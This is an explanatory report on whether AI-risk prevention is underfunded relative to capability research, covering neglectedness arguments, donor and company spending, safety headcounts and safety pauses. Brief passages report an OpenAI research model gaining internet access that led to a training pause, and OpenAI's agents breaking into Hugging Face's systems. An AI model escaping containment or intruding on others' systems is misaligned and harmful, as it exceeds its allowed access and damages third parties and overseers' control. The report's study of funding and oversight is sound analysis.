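# Whether the prevention of AI risk is neglected relative to capability research, and how to measure prevention

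## What the claim of neglect says

For more than a decade, some researchers and donors have called the prevention of risk from artificial intelligence (AI) neglected, meaning that it gets too little money, talent or computing power compared with capability research. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better, faster or more cheaply. An example is finding a way to train a language model to the same standard with half the computing power. Prevention work aims to make serious harm from AI less likely or less severe. It includes technical safety research, security, testing, policy and deliberate delay. One example is checking, before a company releases a model, whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

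Safety research and capability research compete for the same inputs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a frontier company, one that trains AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. The company divides its compute (computing power) among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. Safety's share depends on whether the total includes compute for customers. If a company uses 30 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety and 65 for customers, safety gets 5 percent of all compute and 14 percent of research compute.

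### Three claims in one word

A person who calls prevention neglected may be making any of three claims. The small-share claim is that prevention receives a small part of the total. The slower-growth claim is that prevention grows more slowly than capability research. The shortfall claim is that prevention is underfunded, meaning that the next dollar spent on it would avert more than a dollar's worth of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). Only the shortfall claim bears directly on what anyone should do. People often cite a small share or slow growth as evidence of a shortfall, but one of these claims can be true when another is false, as three invented industries show (money in millions of dollars).

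| Invented industry | Capability research, last year → this year | Prevention, last year → this year | Prevention's share this year | Prevention worth paying for this year | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | 900 → 990 | 5 → 10 | 1% | 8 | Small share |
| Chemical plants | 100 → 300 | 100 → 200 | 40% | 150 | Slower growth |
| Experimental rockets | 500 → 550 | 250 → 450 | 45% | 900 | Shortfall |

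Lift makers spend 1 percent of their research money on prevention because a cheap brake removes most of the danger. Their prevention budget doubled while capability research rose by a tenth, and they now spend more on prevention than the remaining danger justifies. In the chemical industry, prevention also doubled but capability research tripled, so prevention is falling behind even though it still has more money than it can usefully spend. Rocket makers put nearly half their budget into prevention and are raising it quickly, yet they spend only half of what would pay for itself. AI safety could therefore be overfunded even if it gets one cent in the dollar, as lift safety is, or underfunded even if its budget is growing fast, as rocket safety is.

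In the AI debate, people who say prevention is neglected mostly mean that there is a shortfall. Gan cites two examples from 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research, and Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier company Anthropic, argued for slowing development and spending the time gained on safety research. A minimum share makes sense only if companies would otherwise devote too little compute to safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a bleaker view from industry insiders, that the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety.

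Speakers also use different thresholds for neglect. In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, an online discussion from 2023 ("AIS" is AI safety), one participant took the worldwide effort to replace fossil fuels as the benchmark for a problem that is no longer neglected. The participant noted that other people may instead mean to ask whether AI safety is still so short of people that working on it automatically beats every other option. A field could have enough people that this is no longer true and still fall far below the fossil-fuel benchmark.

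People who deny that prevention is neglected also disagree among themselves. McQue (2026), in the NPR guide *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the wider dispute as one among many competing voices. Some critics say the counts omit a great deal of university work on robustness and transparency that isn't labelled AI safety, and that including it would raise the total considerably even at a steep discount. This is a reply to the small-share claim. Others say that companies already pay for safety because customers will not buy a model that misbehaves. This only partly answers the shortfall claim, since customers have less reason to pay for preventing disasters that would fall on other people. A third group thinks the danger is too small or too remote to justify more spending, and can accept that the share is small without seeing it as a problem. *Timeline of AI safety* records dismissive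 comments of this general sort from Mark Zuckerberg in 2017, when Elon Musk was stressing the danger. How much caution an uncertain risk deserves is a separate argument.

### Why a small budget might mean a large effect

The argument that a small budget implies a shortfall comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, set out an early version while choosing causes for the organisation that became Open Philanthropy and, in 2025, Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky asked how much good a victory would do (importance), what the prospects of victory were (tractability), and how many others were already pushing for similar goals (crowdedness). Later versions reversed crowdedness and called it neglectedness. Karnofsky cautioned that the staff could judge the criteria only "at fairly low resolution", and that an area could have plenty of academic research but almost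 no think-tank work.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, turned the list into arithmetic. EA Forum Wiki's *Problem framework* credits that version to Robert Wiblin in April 2016. In its usual form the good that an extra dollar does is the product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

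The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The inner terms cancel, so the equation is true by construction. A smaller budget makes the last ratio larger. An extra $1 million is a 10 percent increase for a field with $10 million and a 0.1 percent increase for a field with $1 billion. If the two fields are equally important and tractable, the $1 million does a hundred times as much good in the smaller one.

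The argument depends on the fields being "equally tractable", meaning that a given percentage increase in the budget solves as large a fraction of the problem in a crowded field as in an empty one. Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave reasons to expect roughly this in *The law of logarithmic returns* and a companion essay on the theory. In the model, a research field is a collection of separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several powers of ten. The hard problems bring no more benefit on average than the easy ones, and researchers start with the easy ones. The field holds about as many problems that cost around $10 million as problems that cost around $1 million, so the harder batch costs ten times as much and brings about the same benefit. Total benefit then grows as *k* ln(*R*), where *R* is the money spent so far and *k* is a constant. The benefit of the next dollar is *k*/*R*,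 so one more dollar has a tenth of the effect in a field with ten times the money.

The logarithmic rule is approximate even under favourable assumptions. Cotton-Barratt tried it on a toy field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working on all 100 at once. As resources rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the return on the next unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, whereas the rule predicts a fifth. The argument also requires that no single discovery far outweigh the rest. Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety was near its beginning when donors first applied this reasoning to it.

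The inference can also fail if other funders are well informed and want the same results as the donor. They will then move their money until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, and a field that stays neglected will be neglected because little can be done there. A donor can therefore learn more from why a budget is small than from how small it is. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, looks for problems where markets and voters give too little weight to the people who would benefit, such as would-be immigrants. An AI catastrophe would partly fit this pattern, because the company responsible would bear only part of the harm and people not yet born can't vote or buy anything.

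Some research may also have little value until it is complete. A half-finished method for verifying that a model is honest, for example, might prevent no accidents. Feng points out that the inference requires concavity, meaning that each extra unit of work adds less than the one before. When results have little value until completed, or when one team's work makes another's more productive, the next researcher can achieve more in a field that already has people in it.

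Estimates of neglect also depend on whose money is counted. Oehlsen tries to total the "relevant" spending on a problem, and typically leaves out private investment and basic research. This may matter little for lead poisoning, Oehlsen's main example, where the relevant total was about $10–15 million a year. For AI, it would exclude most of what companies spend on safety, which many critics of the neglect claim want included. Open Philanthropy, which originated the framework, used to prefer causes with less attention from others, "particularly other major philanthropists". Now called Coefficient Giving, it names donors, businesses and governments together in *Strategic Cause Selection*. It also gives importance significantly more weight than a decade ago, and no longer treats neglect as a requirement, accepting that a crowded cause can still be worth funding.

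Donors and advisers applied this reasoning to AI when the field was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had an explicit programme. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, "a very loose guess"; a later summary of the same estimate gives about $9 million. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours in 2016 rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, which was the lowest-rated of its ten recommended areas. That ratio combined three rough scores, so errors in them multiply. Because spending had almost quadrupled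 in two years, the case for neglect at that time rested on how little was being spent and hardly at all on slow growth.

### Where safety ends and capability begins

Those early totals could change greatly depending on how one grant is counted. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, almost three times what AI Impacts forecast for the whole field. *Timeline of AI safety* lists it among the year's grants in AI safety. But AI Impacts had estimated how much time individual company researchers spent on safety, and for OpenAI and Google Brain at the end of 2016 its estimate was equivalent to only about 0.5 to 1.5 people working full time. A donor who hoped to make OpenAI safer could reasonably count the whole grant as prevention, while someone counting safety researchers could reasonably leave most of it out.

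Particular kinds of research pose a similar problem. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model until the second model scores its answers highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down in full. It also turned text predictors into assistants that people pay for, and it is now an ordinary part of product development.

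Reliability work is similar, since a coding agent that stops deleting the wrong files is both safer and easier to sell. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may help testers find a hidden aim and may also help engineers make the model more efficient. Cybersecurity is harder to classify. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft is prevention. Teaching a model to find flaws in software adds to its capabilities, though defenders can use it to repair those flaws before attackers exploit them. A bank that uses AI to detect intruders is addressing a danger that predates AI.

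One could sort such work by whether it lowers risk more than any resulting gain in capability raises it. People care about this net effect, but determining it requires measuring risk, and safety research can itself speed up capabilities. In practice, those who count the work sort it by subject, which gives the broad definition behind later figures, or by motive, which gives the narrow one.

The broad definition comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. ETO counts a paper as AI safety research if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. Staff labelled articles by hand and used the labels to develop a classifier, which ETO ran on all the English-language AI articles in its database. ETO describes its numbers as estimates and its definition as "broad by design".

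AI Impacts used the narrow definition. It counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly work to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the chance that it causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. For organisations that focus on this only in part, it estimated the relevant share of their budgets.

| Kind of work | Broad definition (ETO) | Narrow definition (AI Impacts) |
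|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | In if alignment with human intentions is the main subject; less likely if the paper stresses benchmark gains | In if the aim is to reduce existential risk |
| Reliability | Robustness in; general gains in accuracy out | Out if done for other reasons |
| Interpretability | In | Out if done for other reasons |
| AI tools that detect intruders | Out | Out |
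| Policy and outreach | Mostly out | In if about superintelligence; near-term AI policy out |

The narrow and broad definitions only partly overlap. AI Impacts included outreach and rationality training, which ETO would not count as research on AI systems. ETO includes work on bias in credit scoring, which AI Impacts leaves out. Subtracting a narrow total from a broad one therefore does not give the amount of ordinary, near-term safety work. Both definitions also miss some prevention. When a company holds back a finished model for two months of extra testing, the cost is mostly lost sales, which don't appear in counts of safety papers or in safety teams' budgets.

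## Counting the money

A spending ratio divides a year's spending on capability research by the same year's spending on prevention. No public account contains either sum, so anyone quoting a ratio has to estimate both from grant lists, company accounts and forecasts. Figures from late 2026 can give ratios from about 10 to 1 to about 750 to 1, depending mostly on what is counted as capability spending. The prevention estimate also has a large gap, because outsiders can see little of what companies spend on safety.

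### What donors give

The fullest current list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund updated on 1 November. The entries for its thirteen funders total about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. AI Impacts, using a narrower definition, found $1.75 million in 2014.

| Funder (millions of dollars) | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
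|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; the foundation was finalising over $130 million in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A plan to give "up to" this much, not all of it to AI |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A plan in a job advertisement |
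| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates and extrapolations |

Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows. Coefficient Giving, for instance, supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. These overlaps have little effect on the total, since the funders most likely to pass on other funders' money are small. A bigger uncertainty is that some funders may not give as much as they plan to. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million of the 2026 total, and if they gave half of that, the total would fall to about $1.5 billion. Some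 of their money also goes to things a strict count would leave out. For example, the OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" covers the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models.

More than half the total comes from Coefficient Giving. The funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of the public grant lists of two funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. Those lists are well out of date. In mid-October they showed only $287 million for 2026 and omitted Coefficient Giving's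 largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving.

A total of grant commitments also counts each grant in full in the year the donor promises it, even if the recipient spends it over several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. Companies mostly record costs as they arise, so comparing a company's 2026 costs with donors' 2026 commitments overstates the prevention work paid for that year.

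The difference may explain why Coefficient Giving's own figures don't seem to add up. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with chief executive Alexander Berger, puts the organisation on track to give away $2 billion this year across all causes, about half of it to global health charities. The other half is too little to cover over $1 billion for AI, the more than $150 million already committed to biosecurity and a growing programme on farm animals. Either the totals count different things, such as payments and promises, or plans grew within a few weeks.

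### What governments and companies spend

Several sources of funding fall outside the bulletin's table. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years ($50 million a year), for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The American government's research agencies run AI Forge, which funds university work on interpretability and control and offers awards of about $1.5 million each in its latest round. The UK AI Security Institute manages the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Two of that fund's backers already have rows in the table, so adding the whole fund would count some money twice.

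A full count would also include government institutes' budgets for their own staff and testing, but these are unlikely to change the total drastically. If governments spent $300 million a year beyond what the table covers, prevention spending would rise from $1.85 billion to $2.15 billion, and a ratio of 45:1 would fall to 39:1.

Companies' own spending could change the comparison much more. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, lists "responsible development" of advanced AI as part of its legal purpose, but the headline costs from the filing don't show how much it spends on that purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, and the trade publication R&D World puts research and development for the same period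 at $9.74 billion. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development cost, but not how much of it went to safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in his close reading *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic, to sound like a normal company, plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that is right, companies' public statements are a poor guide to their safety spending, because a company has reason to make it sound small to investors and large to regulators.

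In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent money on research and development at a rate of about $19.5 billion a year. If 1 percent of that went to prevention, it came to $195 million a year, about as much as Longview hopes to direct. At 5 percent it was nearly $1 billion, which would match Coefficient Giving. At 10 percent it was about $2 billion, more than all thirteen funders together. The share depends largely on how one classifies work such as reliability and training on human feedback.

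### What to count on the capability side

The choice of figure for capability spending moves the ratio further still. Each row below sets a yearly sum against the same $1.85 billion.

| Capability side | Yearly amount | Ratio | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI investment, Goldman Sachs forecast | $1,400 billion | about 750 to 1 | Data centres and chips that serve customers |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's total costs | $164 billion | about 90 to 1 | Serving customers, sales, administration, safety teams |
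| OpenAI's total costs, before pay in shares | $84 billion | about 45 to 1 | The same, for one company |
| Anthropic's research and development | $19.5 billion | about 10 to 1 | Safety research |

The top row starts from a Goldman Sachs forecast, reported by Mills, that businesses will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. It uses a fifth of $7 trillion, or $1.4 trillion a year, and compares this future average with donors' giving in one present year. It also counts every data centre as capability research, although many of the chips will be used only to answer customers' questions. The resulting ratio of 750 to 1 compares the size of the AI industry with that of organised philanthropy for AI safety, and is a poor measure of how researchers divide their effort.

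OpenAI's costs are easier to estimate. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. This implies that it spent $20.9 billion, or $83.6 billion at a yearly rate. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Including that pay raises the yearly rate to $94 billion and makes the ratio about 51 to 1.

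Much of this money pays for running the product. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a series on company accounts by capefearadvisors, reports that nearly half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. That compute was used both to train new models and to serve customers. The 45 to 1 ratio also compares one company's spending with that of an entire field's donors. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion and operating loss of $567 million imply costs of $17.5 billion for the same quarter, and adding them roughly doubles the ratio. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. That probably inflates Anthropic's costs as well as its revenue.

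Research and development is the closest of these measures to capability research as defined here, but the last row covers only Anthropic. A fairer ratio would use the combined research budgets of the frontier companies and count their safety research as prevention instead of capability research. If, for illustration, five companies each spent as much on research and development as Anthropic and put 1 percent of it into prevention, the ratio of capability to prevention spending would be about 34 to 1. At 5 percent it would be 14 to 1, and at 10 percent under 8 to 1. Prevention gets less money in all three cases. An accurate figure for internal safety spending would improve the estimate more than a better list of donors would.

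Comparing long-term spending commitments with annual giving is also misleading. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about 430 times a year's giving, but the company will spend that money over many years.

### Whether prevention is growing more slowly

The slower-growth claim needs two years of figures, and they turn out better for prevention than the levels do.

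| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen funders' giving | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion expected | 3.3 times |
| Coefficient Giving's own AI total | $0.35 billion | over $1 billion expected | at least 2.8 times |
| AI investment | $587 billion | $1,288 billion projected | 2.2 times |
| OpenAI's total costs | $34 billion | $94 billion, at the third-quarter rate | 2.8 times |

The investment figures come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, which adds private funding for AI companies to capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Its 2026 projection assumes that the fourth quarter will match the third. The four companies do not separate AI from their other data centres, so the sum includes some spending unrelated to AI. It can also count a dollar twice if a start-up raises it from investors and then pays it to Microsoft, which builds a data centre with it.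 If these errors were about as large in both years, they distort the growth rate less than the total. By this measure, the ratio of AI investment to donors' giving fell from about 1,040 to 1 in 2025 to about 700 to 1 in 2026.

The growth in donors' giving is probably somewhat overstated, because the 2026 column includes hoped-for amounts and Manifund has no 2025 figure for two funders that were already making grants. Leaving out those two funders reduces the growth from 3.3 times to 3.1 times.

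Other comparisons show capability spending growing faster. Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year while Anthropic's quadruples. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over two years, You's rates imply a ninefold rise at OpenAI and a sixteenfold rise at Anthropic, while Coefficient Giving's commitments will have risen about sixfold in the two years to 2026. So prevention money seems to have grown as fast as the industry in the past year, or slightly faster, but more slowly than the leading companies' compute spending over a longer period. The absolute gap is still widening, since donors are adding about $1.3 billion a year and investors about $700 billion.

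### The same money as evidence of excess

Some critics see these grants as evidence of a lavishly funded campaign. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt traced much of the groups' money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money. The donors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Weiss-Blatt put the donors' combined giving to "existential risk" work at more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published an updated map titled "Nearly $3 Billion".

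That figure is compatible with the smaller ones above because it must cover several years. No single year's giving comes near $3 billion. Manifund's own database, *Trace*, also totals grants over several years. It gathers them from sources such as tax filings, funders' websites and recipients' disclosures, and Manifund's staff fill gaps with guesses labelled as estimates. An AI system assigns most of the cause labels, which Manifund warns may be wrong. The database held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November, with dated grants going back to 2007. A cumulative total includes money that recipients spent long ago, so dividing a single year's investment by it would be misleading.

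The totals also mix activities. The $1 billion in Weiss-Blatt's earlier count covered efforts to study existential risk as well as to reduce it, so it could include both a mathematician's salary and a campaign for a moratorium. If the question is whether safety research keeps up with capability research, $3 billion over many years is small, because OpenAI alone spends that much in about two weeks. If the concern is a few donors' influence on public debate, the relevant comparison is between the campaigning part of the money and what other interest groups spend on campaigning, and by that standard it may well be large. Neither comparison can establish Sacks's inference that the money caused the distrust.

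The two sides compete more directly in election spending. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political committee with money from technology executives and investors, still held more than $31 million at the end of June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to the committee, partly because of a staff revolt.

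The $48 million is less than 3 percent of the prevention total for 2026, so including it would hardly change any of the ratios. In politics, though, safety donors compete with the industry's campaign spending, not its spending on data centres. Industry groups had spent less than their opponents expected, so safety donors were, unusually, serious competitors. Prevention can therefore be well funded in politics even though its total budget is tiny compared with the industry's.

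### Delay that no budget records

Delaying training or a release to reduce risk also costs companies money. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking, and asked them to use it to secure their software. It released a model of the same class, with added safeguards, to customers generally on 9 June. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

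Public figures give rough bounds on the cost of these decisions. OpenAI spends about $227 million a day on everything it does, or $2.5 billion over eleven days, which is more than the thirteen funders expect to give in all of 2026. The pause itself cost much less, because OpenAI kept serving customers and could lend the idle chips to other projects. If the pause wasted a tenth of the $2.5 billion, it cost $250 million, the same as Manifund's estimate for a year of the OpenAI Foundation's giving.

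For Anthropic, the cost would be lost sales. Its revenue in the second quarter was about $11.5 billion. Assuming that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised revenue by 5 percent for two months, the restriction cost nearly $400 million in sales. The true cost could be close to zero if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve many more customers, or much higher if it permanently lost customers to a rival.

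Delay also distorts the ratio. Chips that sit idle during a safety pause still cost money, and accountants will normally keep that cost under research and development, so a company that pauses for safety can appear to spend as much as ever on capability research. But not every pause should count as prevention. OpenAI's September pause followed a containment failure, and part of its cost resembles that of a factory shutdown after an accident.

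How much delay companies will accept in future depends on their rivals. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also says in the filing that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. A delay that costs one company hundreds of millions of dollars in sales might cost each company far less if they all waited together.

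### Donations from AI fortunes

Donors expect the prevention total to rise again, because people made rich by AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80 percent of their equity. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Berger rounded this to about $40 billion a year in the interview with Smith and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

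That sum is for all causes, and Berger admitted to having "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient Giving, since the donors are separate individuals. If 5 percent of it went to preventing harm from AI, the field would receive $2 billion a year, roughly doubling the 2026 total. The timing is also uncertain, because most of the wealth is in shares of companies that were still private when Ransohoff made the estimate. Anthropic was due to list in mid-November at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, but OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Coefficient Giving is nonetheless planning for a large increase in donations. It is spending faster now partly because organisations need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well.

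The same wealth creates a problem of independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI asked two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood depends on philanthropy, including a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Berger defends this arrangement by arguing that governments move too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from Moskovitz's and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune, but much of the future money will come from shares in the companies under investigation.

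The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It argues that a fall in share prices would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the need for audits grew. It is right about the budget. Ransohoff's yearly figure approaches $100 billion if valuations double and donors pay out faster, and a figure that sensitive would fall steeply in a crash. Whether the need for audits would grow depends on the cause of the crash. If investors lost faith because AI progress had stalled, there would be less new danger to audit. The bad case is that capable models stay in use while their makers cut costs and outside auditors lose their grants.

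Dependence could also affect what auditors find, even in a boom. An evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares has some reason to go easy on Anthropic, or perhaps be hard on OpenAI. Mills reports a "trust gap" around independent safety groups because evaluators and companies draw on the same pool of investors and funders.

Some funders have adopted rules against such conflicts. In October Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. The rule covers only Coefficient Giving's own investments, not the fortunes of people who may give to it. Astralis goes further and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. It plans to raise about $100 million this year, which suggests that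 a funder can grow fairly large under that rule. If the whole field adopted it, the field would lose the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million and most of the wave that Ransohoff describes.

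## Counting people, computing power and papers

Frontier companies don't publish their safety budgets, so researchers have estimated effort from how many people work on safety, how much compute they get and how many papers they write. These counts all show that the field has grown quickly, but they differ widely on its size relative to capability research, partly because much of the work on both sides happens inside companies that disclose little about it.

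### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE. McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs for 2022, so by these estimates the field grew from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years.

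McAleese listed 67 technical organisations and nearly 50 non-technical ones, then made an informed guess at each one's FTE count after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. The largest technical entry is the UK AI Security Institute and the largest non-technical one is the European AI Office, with 50 FTEs each.

The company figures are the weakest part. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. These 90 people at four leading companies make up 15 percent of the technical total. McAleese looked for teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from what they publish, so the count probably leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week testing models for dangerous abilities. In the comments on the post, one reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and McAleese accepted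 that the company numbers might be too low.

Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated in *State of AI Report 2022* that large AI labs had 300 safety researchers, up from under 100 a year earlier. That is more than three times McAleese's figure for the four companies in 2025. Companies are unlikely to have cut two-thirds of their safety staff in between, so the two estimates probably defined safety work differently.

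Companies could clear this up by publishing the numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading AI companies. In a questionnaire, the institute asked each company how many full-time equivalent staff worked in its technical safety teams. Five companies replied, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+" for a team that handles immediate product safety.

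Growth rates calculated from the same data can be too low or too high. McAleese fitted a curve to the technical headcount and found growth of 21 percent a year, but the curve is based on the assumption that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind therefore contributes 30 safety researchers to every year since 2010, and the total for 2015 comes to about 50. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered 30 people at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals makes growth look faster than it was, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed.

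Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the technical figures for past years, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might now be 50 to 100 percent above the estimate of 600, or 900 to 1,200 people. Part of the upward revision came from the assumption about constant staff numbers, which weakens this inference. The count is also more than a year old, and donors expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025.

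Nobody has a good count of capability researchers to compare with these figures. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gathers staff data for many frontier companies and archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements every day. But a company's total staff includes salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers, and many engineers work on both capabilities and safety. Outside the companies, anyone making a full count would have to decide whether to include chip designers and the many university groups that make models more accurate. One of McAleese's readers estimated from another chart that the capability workforce grows by 30 to 40 percent a year. That is faster than the 21 percent estimated for safety, but the constant-staff assumption lowers the safety figure, so the comparison only weakly supports the claim that safety is growing more slowly.

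### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), citing about six people who knew the team's work, reported that its quarterly compute budgets never came close to that and that OpenAI routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. McAleese's list for 2025 has 15 technical safety staff for the whole of OpenAI, about ten fewer than that one team had.

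Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. Five of them thought the shortage grew worse after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one thought it began in the team's first days. But all agreed that the team got much less than OpenAI had promised. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

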